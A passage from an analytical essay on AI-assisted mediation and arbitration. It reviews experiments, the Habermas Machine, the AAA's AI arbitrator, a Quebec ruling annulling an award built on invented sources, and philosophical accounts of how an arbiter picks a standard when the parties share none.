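| None | 59 | 54% | No significant change | – |

(For the disputes without a mediator, Hale and Gratch measured emotion at the points where the AI would have stepped in.)

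The differences in how many disputes ended without a deal could easily be due to chance. Hale and Gratch also report that the AI helped the parties reach greater joint gains than the human mediators did, but only where the two sides cared about different things. This result was marginally significant (p = 0.056). They compared joint gains only between the two kinds of mediator, so the study doesn't show that the AI did better than no mediator.

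Outperforming an untrained stranger is a low standard, but a reasonable one for small disputes like a quarrel over a jersey, because few people hire a professional to mediate them.

### One scale for an apology and a refund

To measure joint gains, Hale and Gratch needed to know what a deal was worth to each side. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the four issues. The buyer's weights were fixed at the averages from people who had played the buyer earlier.

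| Issue | The buyer wants to | Buyer's weight | The seller wants to | Average seller's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Get one | 57 | Avoid giving one | 38.9 |
| Buyer's review | Keep it up | 14 | Have it removed | 30.3 |
| Seller's review | Have it removed | 16 | Keep it up | 15.7 |
| Apology | Receive one | 13 | Receive one | 15.1 |

A party's score is the sum, over the four issues, of

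weight × level achieved,

where the level runs from 0 (the worst outcome for that party) to 1 (the best). A partial refund counts as 0.5. Joint gains are the two scores added together, and if anybody walks away, both sides score zero.

Suppose the buyer gets a full refund, both reviews come down and both sides apologise. The buyer scores 57 + 16 + 13 = 86 and the average seller scores 30.3 + 15.1 = 45.4, for a total of 131.4. Without the refund, the buyer would score 29 and the seller 84.3, for a total of 113.3. The refund raises the total because the buyer gives more weight to getting it than the seller gives to refusing it.

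How much two sides can gain by trading depends on how far their priorities differ. Hale and Gratch call this integrative potential, and calculate it as one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights. With b for the buyer's weights and s for the seller's,

integrative potential = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| × |s|).

For the average seller, the steps are:

b · s = 57 × 38.9 + 14 × 30.3 + 16 × 15.7 + 13 × 15.1 = 3,089

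|b| = √(57² + 14² + 16² + 13²) ≈ 62.2

|s| = √(38.9² + 30.3² + 15.7² + 15.1²) ≈ 53.9

integrative potential ≈ 1 − 3,089 / (62.2 × 53.9) ≈ 0.08

This is very low on a scale from 0 to 1, because both sides care most about the refund and only one can get it. If a seller put 70 points on removing the bad review and 10 on each of the other issues, the figure would rise to 0.59, because the buyer could give up the review in exchange for the refund. Sellers' weights varied widely, so many of the disputes probably offered more to trade than the average seller's weights would allow.

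This scale measures an apology and a refund in the same points. Half a refund is worth 28.5 points to the buyer, slightly more than an apology and keeping the review up combined (27). That may fairly describe someone who wants their money back. But the points measure only how strongly a party wants something, so all the parties use what Thévenot calls the grammar of individuals in a liberal public, in which people state preferences and bargain over them.

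The scores don't record why a party rejects a deal, as one of the failed dialogues shows. The seller offers a full refund if the buyer returns the jersey, but objects that the buyer posted a dishonest review without getting in touch first. The buyer refuses to apologise unless the seller admits a mistake. For both of them, the apology is about who was at fault, but the weights cover only receiving an apology, and the study mentions none for having to give one. The seller then says they don't negotiate with such customers, and the buyer walks away. Both score zero, as they would have if they had simply run out of patience, so rejecting a deal on principle would always look like a failure of mediation.

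The weights participants gave their priorities also changed, and those they gave after the dispute correlated only moderately with the earlier ones (0.58). Some people may have filled in the form carelessly, and others may have found out during the argument what mattered to them. In the latter case, a mediator using the first weights would have been steering towards a deal that the party no longer wanted.

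Hale and Gratch give two of the AI's messages as examples of trade-offs. One offers the parties a choice of two packages, the first of which combines an apology from the buyer with a store credit from the seller. On average, the sellers' negative emotion fell after the AI's messages, although the experiments on taboo trade-offs suggest that such offers might cause outrage. This is most likely because a buyer and a seller already have a market relationship, so an offer of money isn't out of place. The participants could also earn up to $3 extra by scoring points, which gave them a reason to treat the quarrel as a trade. Neither condition would apply to parents defending a day-care centre.

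The other message starts by restating what each side wants, but gives none of their reasons. Two messages are too few to show much, and according to the study's coding, which a language model did, the AI asked for clarification and evidence more often than the human mediators. But Hale and Gratch do not report checking whether the AI restated either party's reasons correctly.

### Is a calmer dispute a better one?

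The AI probably calmed the sellers a little. The finding that it lowered negative emotion is statistically stronger than the one about joint gains, but the measure is weak. GPT-4.1 scored each message for several emotions, and Hale and Gratch added up the scores for anger, fear and sadness. When people rated 50 of the messages, their ratings correlated reasonably well with the model's for anger (0.58), but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). For anger alone, the difference between the three conditions narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

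Calm is also a debatable goal. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators said they encourage people to express emotion freely, and other work that treats emotion as a way to find out which of a person's values the conflict threatens. An angry parent who shouts that the city has never cared about this side of the river is making a civic argument. If a mediator gets the parent to say more quietly that the closure is disappointing, the emotion score improves, but the parent is no longer making that argument.

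*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve language models as mediators on 737 Reddit threads in which users insulted each other about games, religion, sport and other subjects. Each model assessed the quarrels, pointing out unfair claims and moments of escalation, and wrote messages to calm them down.

To score the results, Li and colleagues had three leading models draw up principles of good mediation for each thread. A fourth model merged the lists, and three people corrected them. Another language model then marked each mediation out of 10 against the principles. The averages ran from 7.81 to 8.41, with two Claude models at the top. This range is too narrow to show much about which model mediates best, particularly as the judge was a small model marking the work of much stronger ones.

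A small language model played the Reddit users and wrote their replies, so no real user saw the messages. After a mediation, these simulated users wrote fewer toxic words and exclamation marks, but their argumentativeness, meaning the balance of disagreement and politeness, hardly changed. Li and colleagues count the lack of change in argumentativeness as a limit on what mediation achieved. It might be a good sign, since people who drop the insults and go on disagreeing still have their reasons. But nobody compared the reasons before and after, so we can't tell whether the simulated users still had reasons or merely repeated themselves more politely.

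Li and colleagues also compared the AI's messages with human-written mediations of other online conflicts. The AI's messages were longer, more formal and much harder to read, and they asked fewer questions. In the jersey experiment, by contrast, GPT-5 asked for clarification more often than the human mediators did, but the tasks differed. GPT-5 was in a live chat and could expect an answer, whereas the models in the Reddit study wrote to people who would never reply. The human mediators also differed, since the Reddit examples came from trained annotators. An arbiter that needs to find out what a party means would do better to ask in a live exchange than to send one long, balanced message.

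### What it means when everyone accepts

Acceptance looks like a better measure of success than calm, because a mediated settlement needs the parties' consent. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured acceptance in a simulation based on 330 real civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. Language models played both the parties and the mediator in more than 14,000 mediations. A mediation succeeded if every party chose "accept" at the end.

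Chen and colleagues told the simulated parties to behave in different ways. The table gives the results for disputes in which all parties had the same instruction. Satisfaction and consensus run from 0 to 100. For consensus, a language model acting as an outside observer rated how far the parties converged on the main issues.

| Instruction to the parties | Everyone accepted | Satisfaction | Consensus |
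|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 55 | 71 |
| Collaborate | 99% | 61 | 76 |
| Compromise | 99% | 59 | 75 |
| Accommodate the other side | 97% | 53 | 76 |
| Avoid conflict | 37% | 45 | 61 |
| Compete | 11% | 35 | 33 |

Simulated parties instructed to be accommodating nearly always accepted, and looked to an observer as if they agreed, but they were less satisfied than parties given no instruction. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus. Real people surely do the same, as when a tenant agrees to a repayment plan because she is tired of meetings. But these parties gave way because they were instructed to, so the simulation doesn't show how often real people do. The satisfaction scores are also not very reliable. Agreement was weak among three legal experts who rated satisfaction in 50 of the mediations (0.34), and about as weak between the model's ratings and the experts' majority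 (0.36).

Chen and colleagues made two checks that bear on the parties' claims. They compared the mediator's list of disputed points with a list that people had approved, and found a similarity of 0.82 out of 1 for their main model. This measure compares the meanings of words, so a list that said "unequal costs" where the approved list said "unequal treatment" might still score well. They also had legal experts write out how the mediation of 20 of the disputes might have gone and compare these versions with the simulated ones. When judging how fully the solution covered the parties' claims, the experts saw no difference in 17 cases, preferred the human version in two and preferred the simulated one in one. This is decent evidence that the model doesn't overlook demands, but it doesn't show whether the model answered a demand for the reason the party gave.

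The best-known system of this kind measured acceptance by real people. Researchers at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in 2024. It was built for groups with different political opinions, and the question might be whether to lower the voting age to 16. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later article by members of the same team, explain how it works:

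1. Each member of a small group writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. One language model drafts a number of group statements, for instance 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winners.
5. The members rank these, criticise the best one, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

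*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Tessler and colleagues add that groups were less divided afterwards, and that the statements won more approval after the system revised them in response to people's criticism. Their team also removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most to the approval.

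The election also avoids the main weakness of adding up points, because it needs only each person's ranking of the drafts. Adding up points assumes that one person's strength of preference can be weighed directly against another's. Tessler and colleagues, who combined strengths of preference in an earlier version, call that assumption questionable. Hale and Gratch's joint gains depend on the same assumption.

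But the winner of such an election may be a statement without reasons. Suppose that five residents consider three drafts about the day-care centre.

| Draft | Two parents | Two residents worried about the budget | A fifth resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it open, because closure would treat the districts unequally | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Keep it open only if that is the cheapest option | 3rd | 1st | 3rd |
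| Keep it open for another year | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |

The third draft wins because it beats each of the others by three votes to two, although four of the five people would have preferred a draft that included their own reason. Leaving those reasons out isn't necessarily a fault, since a compromise often works because nobody has to state the principle behind it, and the residents may be glad to have another year. It becomes a problem if an official reads the statement a year later and concludes that the parents never mentioned equality.

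The round of criticism lets people restore reasons that the statement left out. Sellers in the jersey experiment could also answer the mediator, but the real Reddit users could not. The team also found that the initial statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that the statements revised after the criticisms gave the minority somewhat more weight. No other check in these studies came as close to testing whether the parties' views survived. But a statement can mention that a minority disagrees without saying why. A simple way to test for this would have been to ask participants, during the ranking, whether each statement gave the reason they had given.

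Later critics have mostly questioned the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises three replies from 2025. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to be structured so that it ends in consensus, and that a system that searches for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what to optimise, which training data to use and which voting rule to apply each involves a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that treating such questions as technical takes the politics out of them. Palomo Hernández's point about design choices is hard to deny, and Tessler and colleagues partly accept it, since they describe the voting rule as something designers could use to strengthen minorities. Volpe's objection has less force against a mediator in a dispute, because the parties have usually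 come wanting an agreement.

*Habermolt* (2026) proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives, which would take people further out of the discussion. It identifies human attention as the remaining bottleneck, because participants still have to read, write and come back. With delegation, each party would need to check that its representative had understood its reasons before anyone could assess whether the mediator had understood them.

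### An AI arbitrator that people hesitate to use

Because an arbitrator's decision is binding, checks on the parties' reasons matter more here than in mediation.

The American Arbitration Association, a large provider of arbitration, released an AI arbitrator in November 2025. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), the tool learned from how human arbitrators reasoned in the association's past construction cases. It handles only two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents, and both parties must agree to use it. The law firm Dechert reports that the association considers the tool "not suitable" at present for complex or subjective disputes with live witnesses.

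Construction contract disputes are a sensible place to start. The parties have usually agreed in advance which documents settle what each owes the other, so most of their criticism will be internal. The tool may never have to deal with anyone who objects to using the contract as the test.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a procedure in which an AI summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the analyses, revises the draft and issues the award. The parties see neither the analyses nor the draft. They can correct a summary that turns a complaint about safety into one about cost, but if the same substitution happens in the analysis, only the human arbitrator can catch it.

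We don't know how often human arbitrators catch such things, because the tool has so little track record. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not issued a single award by March 2026, partly because both sides must consent. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found that many lawyers liked the idea but didn't want to be the first to use it.

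The association measures success in time and money, and says early results show savings of 20–25% of the time and at least 35% of the cost. It was already quoting such figures before the tool had issued any awards, so they can't at first have come from completed cases. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports another estimate from the association, that cases would take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a saving of 40–50%. Neither estimate measures whether the losing party recognised its own argument in the award.

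The association also offers a simulator, which predicts a non-binding outcome from one party's submission. Language models often clear both sides of a quarrel when given each side's account separately, so someone should test whether the simulator predicts a win for both parties in the same dispute. If it does, its predictions will make them less willing to settle.

### An award with invented sources

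The clearest failure of AI in arbitration so far involved a human arbitrator and reached the Quebec Superior Court in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A care provider sought about $1.2 million from a public health authority for beds it said it had kept available without payment. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. The contract required formal notice of the disagreement within 90 days, but the provider's association did not give it until August 2024, so the arbitrator dismissed the claim as late.

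The provider and its association asked the court to set the award aside. They argued that a contract can't shorten time limits set by law, and that the arbitrator had left part of the decision to an AI tool. The court rejected the first argument because a Quebec court can't correct an arbitrator's reasoning, even if it is legally weak, and because an appeal court had already accepted a similar notice requirement.

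The second argument succeeded. None of the legal sources on which the arbitrator had based his own reasoning existed: one article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. There was no direct proof that he had used AI, but the judge, Martin Sheehan, concluded from the invented sources that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority to it and failed to check the result. Sheehan set the award aside and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind.

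The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and accepted that a case with only minor use might end differently. Its main reason was that the parties had picked this arbitrator from a list of ten names and were entitled to his own judgement. The court also quoted an earlier appeal's observation that judges often discover a decision is wrong only when they try to write down reasons for it. An arbitrator who starts from a finished draft may never make that discovery, even if he reviews the draft carefully.

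The court's general remarks about AI are less convincing. It says computer programs follow a programmed logic towards a predetermined result, which doesn't fit language models, and later in the same list of risks it calls AI statistical. The experiments in which GPT-4o followed precedent whatever the facts of the case better support the worry about rigidity.

This award did summarise the parties' arguments and answer the one about time limits, but the answer partly changed the subject. The claimants had argued from a law that binds everyone, which is a civic reason. The award replied that the parties had freely agreed to the deadlines, and that strict deadlines promote "institutional efficiency and predictability", which sounds industrial. Nobody can say whether the software or the arbitrator introduced efficiency, since lawyers routinely defend deadlines in these terms. The court had no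 power to object to this change of standard and could act only because the sources were false. The next section considers whether an arbitrator may introduce such a standard at all.

A better tool would cite real cases and leave no such trace. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would then detect that an arbitrator had relied on AI too much. According to a California Assembly analysis, a California bill would bar arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision to generative AI. The analysis lists the American Arbitration Association among the bill's opponents. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* reports that the bill still contained a ban on delegating decisions as it neared enactment in 2026. Such a ban would also be difficult to enforce against an arbitrator whose citations are correct.

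The Quebec ruling may be less of a threat to the association's own tool, because the court based it on respect for the procedure the parties had chosen, and parties who use the tool knowingly choose AI drafting. Each side can also compare the award with the summary of its claims that it approved, to see whether a reason is missing. But finding an omission might not help much in an American court. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that courts there generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and that even an invented citation might not be enough to overturn an award.

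## On what grounds may an arbiter decide when the parties share no standard?

The Quebec award introduced efficiency as a standard, although the claimants had argued from law. Any arbiter may have to choose a standard in this way when the parties disagree about which one applies. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several methods: measure all values on one scale, work out which standard suits the good in question, rely on a fair discussion, or settle only the result.

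### One scale for equality and savings

In the day-care dispute, two measures could in principle cover both equal treatment and savings. One is welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. The other is willingness to pay, meaning the most each person would give up to get the outcome they want. Economists use it to compare costs and benefits.

The best-known argument for a single scale rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out its assumptions before arguing against building AI systems on it. Each person has complete and consistent preferences, including preferences between gambles, and so does the arbiter. Everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. And if everyone prefers one outcome to another, so does the arbiter. The arbiter must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

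U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here Uᵢ(x) is how strongly person i prefers outcome x, and wᵢ is a fixed weight. Harsanyi thought the weights should be equal, because that is how people would choose if they had the same chance of being anyone affected.

An arbiter who refuses to add up people's interests therefore has to reject one of these assumptions, though they all look harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject completeness. Their example is a person choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option, but that doesn't make the two equally good. If they were, adding 100 euros to one option should settle the choice, and for most people it wouldn't. Someone with such gaps in their preferences has no complete scale for the arbiter to add to anyone else's.

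Willingness to pay avoids comparing feelings, but it depends on how much money people have. Suppose closing the centre saves 300,000 euros a year and 60 families use it. If each would pay at most 4,000 euros a year to keep it, the total is 240,000 and the centre closes. In a richer neighbourhood where each family would pay 6,000, the total is 360,000 and an identical centre stays open. The parents were complaining about this kind of inequality. An economist can correct for it by counting a poorer family's euro as more than one, and any weight above 1.25 would save the centre. But choosing the weight means deciding how much equality matters, which is what the parties disagree about.

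Defenders of a single scale can reply that every decision already trades one value against another. A city that closes the centre has shown that it will not pay 300,000 euros a year for equal treatment, and it might as well say so. That is a good argument for publishing the figures, but a price inferred from a decision can't show whether the decision was right.

Some comparisons are also easy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that one person's severe illness outweighs another's inconvenience in wearing a mask, and that people readily weigh quality against cost when they buy groceries. An arbiter can reasonably use a common measure for the parts of a dispute where the parties already make such comparisons, such as whether a longer bus route is worth the fare.

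### A proper place for each good

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer rejected a single scale for distributing goods. He argued that how a good should be distributed depends on what it means to the people who share it. Medical care should go to the sick, public office to the qualified, and ordinary consumer goods to whoever buys them. Walzer thought inequality within each of these spheres could be just, but that it was unjust to use an advantage from one sphere to get goods in another, for instance by paying a judge for a verdict.

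This would explain why some parents would be insulted by an offer of 2,000 euros to drop their complaint. It also seems to give an arbiter the manageable job of identifying the good and applying the standard that belongs to it.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that people often disagree about what a good means, and that they most need a theory of justice when they do. A parent and a city treasurer can disagree about day care without either misunderstanding the word. The parent may see it as the first stage of schooling, which every child should have on equal terms, while the treasurer may see it as one of many services competing for the same budget.

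Walzer answered that a just society respects such disagreements by giving people institutions in which to express and settle them. That is sensible advice for a society, but it doesn't help an arbiter, who is one of those institutions and still has to decide.

Boltanski and Thévenot's theory makes the difficulty worse, because it ties orders of worth to situations, and people can judge the same object in several orders. Spheres are more useful for checking a test that the parties have already accepted. If the city and the parents agree that need should decide which centres stay open, the arbiter can ask whether a centre stayed open because a councillor's children go there.

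### Reasons that everyone could accept

The philosopher John Rawls accepted that free people will keep disagreeing about religion and the good life. According to Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), he thought they could still reach an "overlapping consensus", even if a deep consensus on his own theory of justice was impossible. People would support the same political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. On basic political questions, officials should then give reasons that other citizens could reasonably accept.

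Jürgen Habermas put more weight on the discussion itself. He held that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in a discussion that excludes nobody and in which only the better argument counts.

Under both views, an arbiter could not close the centre on the ground that scripture tells mothers to stay at home. But neither view helps to decide between the parents and the city, since any citizen could accept both equal treatment and careful spending as reasons. Boltanski and Thévenot's orders already meet a similar test, because in their account a legitimate justification is one that the speaker could defend to any newcomer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that people would agree much even on principles once such a test had been applied. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he argues that people in a democracy disagree about what is right as well as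 what is good, and that many of them distrust abstractions altogether.

A fair procedure may achieve more than searching for shared reasons. People often accept a ruling they dislike because they think the court reached it properly, and parents who have had a full hearing may accept a school closure they still consider wrong. But once everyone has spoken, the arbiter still needs a test for deciding the dispute, unless the procedure ends in a vote or a lottery.

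People can also disagree about what the procedure should be. Quebec's hearings on shale gas were courteous, but their mandate excluded the moratorium that one side wanted. A follower of Habermas would reply that the hearings didn't meet Habermas's condition, because they excluded a proposal before anyone had argued about it. That is correct, and it helps an arbiter recognise a bad hearing, but it doesn't tell the arbiter what to decide if the parties still disagree after a good one.

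### Agreeing on the result alone

Sunstein's own solution is an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on the result and on a modest reason for it without agreeing on deeper principles. For example, people may support a law that protects endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because an obscure plant might one day yield a medicine. They can apply the law together without settling whose reason is right.

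Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, says that people who cannot agree on an abstraction should move to something more particular.

The United States Sentencing Commission faced roughly this problem when it wrote guidelines for criminal sentences. Some people wanted its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members ranked them differently. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in punishment to the amount of crime. The commission adopted neither theory and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had given.

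Sunstein gives several arguments for such agreements. Judges have little time and must go on working together. A narrow ruling leaves room for people to change their minds, as they have about which kinds of discrimination resemble racial discrimination. It is also easier on the losers, because "they lose a decision, but not the world." If a court rejects the parents' case because the distances to other centres are short, the parents can still argue for equal treatment next year, which they couldn't do if it had held that equality has no place in budget decisions.

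Sunstein admits that people can agree on something unjust, and that the commission may have built past ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines. He thinks most cases don't require judges to examine deeper principles, but that they should do so when a commitment rests on a clear error of fact or logic, when it denies the basic dignity of all human beings, or when they can't decide the case otherwise.

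Panels also face a technical problem. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), who study how courts decide as groups, show that the majority view on the reasons can contradict the majority view on the result. Suppose three arbitrators may order the city to keep the centre open only if closing it would treat people unequally and the city can afford to keep it open.

| Arbitrator | Would closure be unequal? | Can the city afford the centre? | Keep it open? |
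|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The centre closes if they vote on the result, but stays open if they vote on each question and combine the answers. A panel of AI models would have the same problem, so whoever sets it up should choose the voting method before anyone sees the votes.

In both incompletely theorized agreements and compromises between orders of worth, people cooperate without ranking their principles. But a compromise, such as sharing the centre with a second district, has to include something for each order. That isn't necessary for the law on endangered species, because its groups of supporters all wanted the same thing already.

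Sunstein was also writing mainly about agreement among judges. The losing party in a lawsuit hasn't agreed to anything, and a single arbitrator, human or AI, has no colleagues to agree with. His advice therefore reduces to a rule for writing the decision, which is to give the narrowest reason that is enough to decide the case. This rule protects the loser's wider beliefs but does not explain why the arbitrator may use even that narrow reason.

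### Agreements that an arbiter should refuse

Sometimes both parties are content with a settlement they should never have made. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the philosopher Avishai Margalit generally favours compromise for the sake of peace, but thinks people should not make what he calls rotten compromises, whatever they would gain from them. A rotten compromise is an agreement that establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation. His examples include the acceptance of slavery in the American constitution.

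The victims of a rotten compromise are often people who took no part in the negotiations. Suppose the city and the parents agree to keep the centre open and save money by refusing the children of undocumented immigrants. Both sides get what they wanted, and the excluded families may be afraid to complain. Margalit's definition probably doesn't cover this agreement, because one rule at one day-care centre is not a regime. But it is objectionable for a similar reason, because it treats some children as if they did not count. It also violates Boltanski and Thévenot's condition of common humanity.

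This limit is deliberately narrow. An arbiter that called every unequal bargain rotten would block most settlements and replace the parties' judgement with its own. A tenant who gives up a claim for less than it was worth may have made a bad deal, but nobody has been humiliated. The arbiter should ask who loses out under an agreement, whether they had a say in it, and whether it degrades them or only leaves them with less than they wanted.

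### Who gave the arbiter that power?

A mediator can suggest any of these approaches and leave the choice of order to the parties. An arbitrator's choice of test binds people who may reject it, so the arbitrator needs authority to use the test as well as a good philosophical argument for it.

The law of commercial arbitration has a clear rule about this. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) publishes a Model Law, a text that countries can adopt as their own legislation on international commercial arbitration. Article 28 tells arbitrators where to find their standard:

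1. They apply the rules of law that the parties have chosen.
2. If the parties have not chosen any, they apply the national law indicated by the rules for deciding which country's law governs a dispute.
3. They decide *ex aequo et bono* (by what is right and good) or as *amiable compositeur* (a French term for an arbitrator with similar freedom) only if the parties have expressly authorised it.
4. In every case, they follow the terms of the contract and take the customs of the trade into account.

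Under the third rule, arbitrators may decide by principles they believe to be just, without referring to any body of law, but they cannot give themselves this power. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Ex aequo et bono* (2018) explains that arbitrators get their powers from the parties, so arbitrators who ignored the parties' intentions and decided by fairness would abuse their discretion. An early version of the rule had the restricting word "only" in brackets, and Sekstelo (2021) reports that the prevailing view was to keep it. Sekstelo also cites similar rules in French, Swiss, Belgian, Dutch and Lithuanian law.

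By this standard, the Quebec arbitrator's remark about efficiency was probably within his powers. He was enforcing deadlines in a contract, as the fourth rule requires, and efficiency was one of his reasons for applying them strictly. He would probably have exceeded his powers if he had found that the contract favoured the provider but ruled against the provider because that was more efficient.

The same principle applies to the day-care dispute, although the Model Law was not written for disputes between parents and city councils. The arbiter should first look for a test that the parties have already chosen or the law already prescribes, such as one in a statute on equal access to public services. If there is one, the arbiter should apply it even if another test seems wiser.

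Permission to decide by "fairness" may not be enough for an AI arbitrator, since fairness means something different in each order of worth. If the parties specify nothing more, the model will use whichever order it defaults to. They would do better to name the test, for instance that the arbiter must first compare what each district has within walking distance, and then choose the cheapest option that leaves the districts equal. The city might refuse this clause because it puts equality before cost. Parties can probably agree on such a clause more easily before a dispute starts, when neither knows whom it will favour.

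If the parties can't agree on a test and the law doesn't provide one, an arbiter without further authority should decline to decide and say why. But declining is rarely neutral. If the closure is due in June, an arbiter who withdraws in May has in effect let the city win. The arbiter can reduce the harm by asking the city to wait until a court or an elected council has chosen the standard.

Under Article 30 of the Model Law, parties who settle during the proceedings can also ask the arbitrators to record their settlement as an award, which then has the same force as any other. Arbitrators normally have to give reasons for an award, which is awkward for a compromise, but a recorded settlement needs none, so nobody has to state a principle behind it. The arbitrators can object to recording a settlement, so they can refuse one that degrades somebody who isn't there.

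### Three proposals for AI systems

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act in line with human values, face a larger version of this problem, because a system that millions of people use has to act even though they disagree about what it should do. Three recent proposals reject the idea that it should simply satisfy as many preferences as possible.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference records which option somebody ranks higher but not why. In their proposed model, people evaluate the options by each value separately, put those values on a common scale where they can, and then decide, though they sometimes can't rank options because the values don't compare. They think AI systems should follow standards that suit the systems' roles and that the people affected have negotiated.

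In their example, most users might say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, but it may still be right to give the copyright holders a veto. In the day-care dispute, an agent built this way would report the effects on equality and on cost separately, without combining them into a score. It would also follow whatever rules people had accepted for mediators or arbitrators.

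When people can't agree on the rules, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the system could follow rules people would hypothetically agree to, or that each side could use its own AI system where this does little harm to others. Using separate systems doesn't help when there is only one day-care centre. Relying on hypothetical agreement is risky in arbitration, because a model that works out what the parties would have agreed to may just find its own default order. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people will agree on rules more easily than on a scale for ranking all outcomes. This is plausible, and the Model Law is a modest example, since countries with very different legal traditions have adopted it.

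*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) calls for "thick models of value", structured descriptions that record why people hold a value and distinguish values from passing tastes, addictions and slogans. The paper argues that plain text is inadequate for this. An AI system told to "be helpful" can't tell from those words whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

When two values conflict, one suggestion is to look for a third that explains when each should come first. Honesty and tact, for instance, may both be part of respecting the person one is talking to. In the day-care dispute, an agent might propose that public money should give every child a good start. Savings would then justify closure if the city spent them on children who were worse off, but not if it spent them on a new car park.

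If both sides accepted this, they would have the higher principle that compromises usually lack, and their agreement would be harder to attack. But the broader value may favour one side, and "every child" already sounds closer to the parents' position than to the treasurer's.

The best evidence for this approach comes from a study by Klingefjord and colleagues, some of whom also wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*. The researchers used a language model to ask Americans what they would pay attention to when choosing ChatGPT's reply in hard cases, such as a Christian girl considering an abortion. People who had wanted to quote the Bible to her moved on to considerations such as whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph"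 to find the values that the group considered wisest. Of a representative sample, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

This is encouraging, but the participants were advising a chatbot and had nothing at stake. Parents about to lose their day-care centre may be less generous about a process that goes against them. The method also filters out criteria that are only a means to something else, and *Full-Stack Alignment* gives "acquiring wealth" as an example. An arbiter that used this filter might discard the city's market argument before the hearing began.

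Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, doubt that such reconciliation is the right goal. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people would eventually agree if they had enough time and information. Some disagreements end when people learn more, they say, but others come from incompatible values, and the task then is to manage the conflict. Societies do this with courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise. They therefore argue that AI systems should learn the context they work in, let communities adapt them, keep adjusting to feedback, and answer to several centres of authority instead of one.

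An agent that followed this advice would look up how the city normally settles disputes over closures and make sure the parents could use that process. It would not try to change anyone's mind about equality. The advice works less well when the two sides belong to communities with different norms. In one of Leibo and colleagues' examples, a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Adapting the system to the local community won't help there until somebody decides whose norms apply.

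A reader of the version that Leibo and colleagues posted on an online forum objected that some practices are atrocities that people should oppose even if a community considers them essential. Leibo and colleagues had anticipated the charge of relativism in the post, arguing that norms may vary but methods of keeping the peace can still be sound or unsound, and that societies can defend a ban on war crimes as a practical principle that protects coexistence.

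It would not be enough, however, for an arbiter to ask only whether an arrangement keeps the peace.

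## How would an agent handle one such dispute from start to finish?

The following invented case shows one way an AI agent could handle such a dispute. Researchers have studied some of the steps separately, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

A town owns a hall with 52 Friday evenings a year, and three groups want them.

| Party | Request | Reason | Order of worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter | 40 evenings, at 900 euros each | People will pay to come | Market |
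| Amateur theatre company | 20 evenings | It has played there for forty years | Domestic |
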